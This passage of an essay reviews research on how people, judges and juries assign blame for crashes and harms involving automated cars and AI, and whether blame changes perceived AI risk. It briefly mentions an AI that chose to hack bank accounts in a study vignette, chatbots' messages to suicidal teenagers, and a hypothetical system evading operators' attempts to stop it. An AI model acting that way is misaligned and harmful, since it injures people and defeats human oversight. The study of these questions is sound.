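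Judges showed a similar bias. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) surveyed 967 American and Canadian judges at training conferences. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building confused either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving taxi with nobody on board. All read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

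In one experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges gave the self-driving taxi 52% of the fault on average and the human-driven taxi 43%. A plaintiff who was mostly at fault would receive nothing, so the pedestrian would have recovered some money from 67% of the judges when the taxi was self-driving and 51% when a human drove it. Some judges read a version that named the human driver, and they gave Brad 39% of the fault, DeShawn 43% and Bonnie 47%. The 9-point gap between software and human drivers was about as large as the 8-point gap between Bonnie and Brad, although the difference in average fault between Bonnie and Brad wasn't statistically significant.

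In the other experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award for the same injury was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human was driving. The median was $100,000 in both cases, but 13% of judges awarded nothing when a human was driving, compared with 6% when the taxi was self-driving.

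People may hold the maker of an automated car liable for a crash even if the car did nothing wrong. De Freitas and colleagues studied such crashes in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*. Participants noticed that the person in the automated car had no control, and imagined that this person would have done more to avoid the crash if they had been driving. Participants therefore judged the automated car's maker more liable than either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car. People who distrusted automated cars were more likely to reason this way. If jurors do the same, a company like Waymo could face claims over crashes in which another driver hit its car.

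### Why the results differ

Awad and colleagues compared blame for a machine with blame for the human sharing the same car, while Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a machine with a human driver in another version of the story. Both results can be true, because people may expect more of software than of an ordinary driver and still think that a human supervisor should have caught its mistake. Liu and Du's result is harder to reconcile with the others because their crashes had one cause, and in Awad and colleagues' single-error stories it made little difference to blame whether the error was the human's or the machine's.

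Blame also depends on the level of automation. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen and colleagues, 2020), 396 people rated how much blame the vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government each deserved. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy more directly, although their story was about an AI system hacking into bank accounts, not a death. If the user had told the AI to hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. If the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 50 and 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal. People seem to care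 most about who made the harmful decision. That distinguishes a driver supervising Autopilot, who still decides whether to watch the road, from a passenger in a driverless taxi, who makes no driving decisions.

However, people sometimes assign responsibility by role, even to someone with no control. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance so automated that the crew never had to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 21 (62%) chose the crew on board, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency runs, 19 (56%) still chose the crew, even though respondents trusted the ambulance less on those runs.

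Most of these respondents would blame a crew that could one day include them or their colleagues. But the sample is very small, and the survey didn't say what went wrong or whether the crew could have intervened. Some respondents may have assumed that a crew member still had to supervise. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found another possible reason in *Not in Control, but Liable?*. Their participants held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible because they expected the occupants to foresee that the car might cause harm.

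Results can also depend on which parties participants are asked to consider. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. An experiment that leaves out the developer may therefore overstate how harshly people judge the user. In Awad and colleagues' second study, each participant rated the human and either the car or the company.

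People judge a crash partly by imagining how it could have gone differently, as Hitchcock and Knobe's account of causal selection predicts. If a human was at the wheel, people can easily imagine that person braking. De Freitas and colleagues' participants imagined a driver who wasn't there. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024) used six crash scenarios in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*. People blamed the autonomous car more than a human driver in five scenarios, but blamed the human much more in the sixth. The difference depended on whether the driver could have foreseen the danger, which suggests that people expect humans to be better at anticipating trouble.

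### Blaming a machine and holding it responsible

Awad and colleagues couldn't tell what their participants meant by blaming the car. They note that people can blame a forest fire for destroying their homes without wanting to punish the fire, and participants may have blamed the car in the same way. Participants may instead have thought the car deserved punishment, or used it to stand for the company. They gave the car and the company similar ratings, which fits the idea that the car stood for the company.

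One way to study whether people blame the machine is to have them divide fault with it as an option, then again without it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. None of the cases involved a death. When the AI system was an option, 36% of participants assigned it some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

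Three participants gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In their second answers, they differed in how they treated the AI's 15%. If "the AI" were just another name for the company that deployed it, the AI's share should have gone to that company.

| What happened to the AI's share | Victim | Company | User | Victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss |
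|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it went to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| The others' shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The victim and the user gained, and the company's share fell | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column assumes that the victim's own fault reduces the damages by the same percentage, and that everyone else pays the rest. Among the answers that had blamed the AI, the share of the victim, the user or both went up in 73%, including those that only scaled up the remaining shares, and the victim or user gained more than scaling would explain in 27%. So for many participants, "the AI" didn't just mean the company. They also didn't seem to think of it as a person, since the fault they assigned to it correlated at most weakly with how far they believed that the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

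A real verdict form lists only people and organisations, so nobody can see how much fault jurors would have assigned to the machine. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that jurors may assign some of that fault to the victim instead. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors that the company is legally responsible for what its system does, if that is the law in that state.

People's reasons for blaming a machine may be informative even if it can't be responsible. Killoran and Park (2026) sort these reasons into three kinds in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS. The first is "ignorance", where people blame the system because they can't tell how it works, which suggests that its makers should explain it better. The second is "diminished control", where people complain that the system overruled them or left them unable to intervene, a sign that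 it has taken over decisions a human should make. The allegation that naviHealth disciplined staff who departed from nH Predict's estimates would fit here. The third is "condemnation", where people think the system did something that should never be allowed, as many did when they read what chatbots had written to suicidal teenagers.

Killoran and Park argue against holding the AI responsible, because that would let the people who designed and deployed it escape responsibility. They argue that investigators should treat blame directed at the AI as a clue about which people to examine. This is sensible as long as the clue is only a starting point. After the Minab strike, many people blamed Claude, but later reporting pointed to old military records and to Maven. The clue may also be weakest where investigators most need it, because if people blame a machine less when a human shares control,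 they will complain less about the systems that leave an operator in a moral crumple zone.

Public blame doesn't reliably make a company respond either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. In about 45% of the incidents, a single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system, so it was clear whom to ask for an explanation. Yet these made up only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer, mostly deepfakes, were 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response.

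The researchers found that 97% of the reports labelled as responses weren't official acknowledgements from a developer or deployer, so those percentages don't show that anonymous deepfake makers are more accountable than large companies. Many of these reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done, often because there was no company to pursue. When companies did comment, they were often replying to a journalist, and they often blamed the user or another firm. After a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it themselves. The database relies on news reports, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

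### Experiments and real cases

In cases of shared control, juries and prosecutors have mostly blamed the human more than the machine, as Awad and colleagues predicted. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber, and Kevin Aziz Riad but not Tesla. One jury put no blame on Tesla for an Autopilot crash, and the Benavides jury assigned Tesla half as much fault as the driver.

Prosecutors' choices are weak evidence of public opinion, because they depend on which crimes the law defines and what prosecutors can prove. Ordinary people may be less inclined to blame only the driver. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment based on a crash much like the one in Tempe, in which the automation malfunctioned and a distracted driver failed to intervene. Only a bare majority of participants thought the driver should bear full legal responsibility.

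Marchant and Bazzi concluded in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that makers of autonomous vehicles were right to worry about lawsuits. The Benavides verdict fits both this prediction and Awad and colleagues' seemingly contradictory one, because Tesla had the smaller share of the fault and still faced large punitive damages. Awad and colleagues' blame ratings don't measure how much jurors might want to punish a company for what it did before a crash.

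Vignettes also leave out much of what happens in a trial. Participants in Awad and colleagues' early studies earned between 30 and 60 cents for reading a few paragraphs and answering questions. They didn't hear experts disagree or have to reach a verdict with other jurors. They also knew that nobody had died and nobody would pay. Awad and colleagues reply that hypothetical stories predict people's judgments of others better than they predict people's own behaviour. That may be true, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence and discussion.

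The results may be out of date too. Awad and colleagues ran their first three studies in 2016 and 2017, before most people had seen a driverless car. Rachlinski and Wistrich surveyed some of their judges in 2017 and thought the bias they found might fade as the technology became familiar.

Researchers give the human and the machine the same error so that any difference in blame must come from who made it. Their findings are hard to apply to real cases, mainly because real errors are rarely equal. For example, Vasquez's last look away from the road lasted seconds, whereas Uber had weakened its safeguards months earlier. A jury's 67 to 33 split of the fault, as in Benavides, could reflect a bias against humans, a bias against machines, or an accurate view of what each side did.

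## Does blame for a death change how dangerous people think AI is?

Someone who reads that an automated car caused a fatal crash may start to fear other automated cars, or AI in general, while someone who reads that the driver caused it may conclude only that drivers should pay attention. Public opinion, and perhaps policy, would then depend partly on who or what investigators and courts blame. This argument has three steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

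| Link | What would have to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From attribution to news | Reporters repeat the cause that an institution names | Weak: single cases that point both ways |
| From news to perceived risk | People think AI is more dangerous when a story blames the machine | Moderate for alarming news in general, indirect for blame |
| From perceived risk to policy | Fear leads governments to change the rules | Weak: historical examples, with counterexamples |

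### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

The number of people a technology kills is a poor guide to how much people fear it. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. Two factors explained most of the pattern in the ratings. "Dread" risks seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while "unknown" risks are unfamiliar or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. When other researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later, Americans ranked the risks in nearly the same order.

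People also fear a risk much more when others impose it on them than when they take it voluntarily, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*. Joshua Brown chose to use Autopilot, but Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, argue that people treat some accidents as signals of what is to come. A train wreck that kills many people may have little effect on anyone but their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody fully controls the technology and that worse is coming. Scientists, agencies, activists, journalists and friends can all strengthen or weaken the signal as they pass it on. The paper gives smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious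 risks that attracted relatively little public interest.

Their main example of a strong signal is Three Mile Island. They thought the radiation released there was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power around the world. Operators also began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

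Kasperson and colleagues suggest that the wider effects of an accident often depend less on how many people it hurts than on other judgments, including whether people can blame one of the main participants. But they don't say whether blaming an operator makes people more or less afraid. Blame could reassure people that the technology is sound, or convince them that the people operating it are careless. Their framework is hard to test because it can explain either result afterwards.

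### From the official cause to the reader

Reporters sometimes simplify an official cause, as when NHPR turned the NTSB's probable cause of the Tempe crash into "the main cause". But they also decide for themselves what to emphasize. Journalists picked different causes from the same Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, and headlines about Tempe shifted from Uber to the driver within days, long before the NTSB had reached any findings. To measure how much official findings influence coverage, researchers would have to compare many stories published before and after the findings came out.

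Institutions can also limit what the public hears about a risk by limiting what they investigate. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide mainly through food and water, because the public was worried about those sources, although the agency knew that leaded petrol was another significant one. As Kasperson and colleagues point out, the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

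There is better evidence that the tone of a story affects fear. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues gave people invented news stories about a public agency dealing with a local hazard. In two experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. This suggests that a bitter dispute over who caused a death could raise fear, whichever side wins. However, the stories weren't about AI, and the researchers varied how the agency and the public behaved, not who was blamed.

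### When one algorithm fails

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, come closer to testing the effect of blame. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, they examined how far people generalise from one failure to another. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person.

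The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. It also remained when participants learned that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong on average. The researchers attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as similar to one another. When they told participants that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, too close to show a real difference.

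Generalising from one system to another is sometimes reasonable. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, so a failure in one plane was excellent evidence about the rest. Uber's failure to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was much weaker evidence about Waymo, which had built its own software. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. Seeing a person in the road is such a task, so a crash like the one in Tempe may make a system seem worse at other tasks than it is.

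The main limitation of Longoni and colleagues' experiments is that participants who read about a human error then rated another human, so the results don't show whether blaming a human makes people less afraid of algorithms. The errors also concerned benefits rather than deaths, and each story had a single decision-maker, unlike a crash in which a driver and a car both failed. The most direct test would keep the facts of a death the same, vary only the official finding of blame, and then measure how dangerous participants think AI is, but none of these experiments did that.

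### How much safer than a human driver?

People may demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers even before anyone dies. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, participants said that to accept a ride, they would on average need a human driver to be safer than 68% of American drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

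This is partly because most people think they drive unusually well. In the second study, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. In the third, half the participants learned about this common bias, which lowered their average rating of themselves from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less of human drivers, but what they required of self-driving cars did not clearly change.

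*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) indirectly measured how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars would have to be for people to accept them. It used a method introduced in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Participants in China and South Korea saw a series of death rates, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was acceptable. Some were told that people were driving and others that the cars drove themselves. Comparing the two groups' answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers.

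That means cutting the risk by 75% to 80%. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. If the same standard applied to injuries in the United States, Waymo would already meet it, but it hasn't driven enough miles to show that it meets the standard for deaths.

But people's stated limits don't predict their behaviour very well. Half the South Koreans surveyed accepted a death rate from human driving of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The real rate was over eight times as high, yet South Koreans continue to drive. The difference between the limits for human-driven and self-driving cars may be more informative than either limit. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk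 less acceptable in the self-driving car, which the researchers traced to lower trust, not greater fear.

High standards can lead to more deaths if they delay a safer technology. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. They also warn that promises of safety can make a death look like a betrayal. They describe an earlier experiment in which people awarded higher punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did.

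### Fear before and after the Tempe crash

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The 10-point rise after Herzberg's death in March 2018 looks like an effect of the crash. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) called the rise significant, and according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, AAA blamed recent high-profile accidents for the continuing fear in 2019. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. If each survey included about 1,000 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be roughly 6 to 14 points.

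But Walter Huang also died in his Tesla between the two surveys, five days after Herzberg, so even if a crash caused the rise, we can't tell which one. The late 2017 figure was also unusually low. Fortune (2017) had reported 78% at the start of that year, so some of the 2018 rise may have been a return to a more typical level. Fear rose even more between 2022 and 2023, from 55% to 68%, without a comparable death involving a driverless car. Since fear can change this much for other reasons, we can't tell from the surveys how much of the 2018 rise was due to Tempe.

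The survey also had no question about whom people blamed. With one, researchers could have checked whether fear rose more among those who blamed Uber's software than among those who blamed Vasquez. Even then, they couldn't have told whether the blame or the fear came first, because people who already feared self-driving cars might have been quicker to blame the software. In a stronger design, researchers would compare people interviewed just before a crash with people interviewed just after it, and ask both groups about an unrelated technology to check whether any change was specific to self-driving cars.

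More recent surveys show different trends. AAA's annual figure for fear of self-driving cars fell from 71% in 2019 to 61% in 2025, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that the share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13% in a year. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that people became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars over the same six years, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. This survey included only drivers who knew something about vehicle automation, which may explain part of the difference.

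*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where robotaxis operate, doubted the safety of services like Waymo, though only 5% had recently used one. By October, Americans in general seemed to be growing more open to robotaxis, according to Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Unease about driverless cars also has causes other than deaths. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uncomfortable with them, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons feared job losses most.

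General opinion of AI barely changed after the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide. Pew Research Center polls found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, two months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, and 50% in June 2025. Such a broad question could easily miss a change in parents' views of chatbots.

Public fear does not reliably lead to stricter rules either. US regulators eased crash reporting requirements for automated cars in June 2025, five months after AAA found that 61% of drivers were afraid of such cars. Regulators can also act before public opinion has time to change, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash.

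### Would people treat a death as a warning?

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from. Others argue that attention to catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Both views assume that concern about one kind of risk affects concern about the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings that AI threatens humanity draw attention away from the harm it already does. Participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe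 that threatens humanity by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

Warnings about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence that they did was a fall of 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, in how serious people thought the effects of immediate harms would be. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger study found a small, non-significant rise instead. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule that worrying about one danger rarely makes people worry less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that existential risk could still draw funding and regulators'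 attention away from other problems, even if individuals aren't distracted.

A warning shot would have to work in the opposite direction, with a present harm increasing belief in a future catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, and their data are public, so other researchers could study this. But the immediate harms that worried participants most were ones like bias, misinformation and job losses, and a death with a named victim might affect people differently.

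Another objection to hoping for a warning shot is that people will blame the accident on human error. Nearly every accident involves some human mistake, so the company will usually have someone to blame and a reason to do it. The 737 MAX partly supports this objection, because it kept flying after the Lion Air crash while suspicion fell on the pilots and maintenance. But the FAA privately knew how dangerous the design was and still let the plane fly, so more accurate public blame might not have been enough to ground it.

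Three Mile Island is the best counterexample to the idea that blaming a person makes a technology seem less dangerous, because the accident changed the nuclear industry even though people blamed the plant's operators. Their confusion may have suggested that nobody could reliably control a reactor. The inattention of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, looked more like one person's lapse, which is easier to dismiss. If this is right, blaming human error weakens a warning mainly when people think a better operator would have prevented the accident.

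Even a death that everyone blames on AI may be weak evidence of catastrophic risk. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle has failed at its task, whereas most fears of catastrophe concern systems that are very good at their tasks and escape human control. A death caused by a system that had evaded its operators' attempts to stop it would be much stronger evidence. People who treat every fatal error as a sign of coming catastrophe may be generalising too far, as Longoni and colleagues' participants did.

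### Two opposite mistakes

Blaming operators can hide a dangerous design. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants were told that an algorithm had failed in one state, then asked about a second algorithm in another. They rated its likelihood of error at 5.39 if it worked alone, but at only 4.30 if a person made the final decision, about the same as for a person working without an algorithm. The lower rating is sometimes justified, but Vasquez also had the power to overrule the software, and Uber's own records showed that some safety drivers weren't watching the road.

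The same mistake may affect opinions of partial automation. The AAA Foundation found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers came to trust it more and think it safer, despite the lack of good evidence that it prevents crashes. People may simply like what they have used, since Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that drivers trusted such features much more after trying them. They may also blame the crashes on other drivers. A survey in Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks to road safety. Some drivers do misuse these systems, but the word "misuse" leaves out why the car's design allows it.

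Blaming AI can make it seem more dangerous than it is. If robotaxis are as safe as the injury figures suggest, misleading headlines about crashes like the one in Dallas could lead to more injuries by persuading people to use ordinary cars instead. Blaming AI can also hide the choices people made in building and using a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may obscure these choices by overstating how independent the system is.

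Both mistakes are possible after the same event, and they lead to different remedies. After the strike on the school in Minab, the US military began using AI more widely to check its intelligence. That makes sense if the problem was an old record that nobody had time to correct, but if staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, giving them another automated check to trust could make the next mistake harder to catch.
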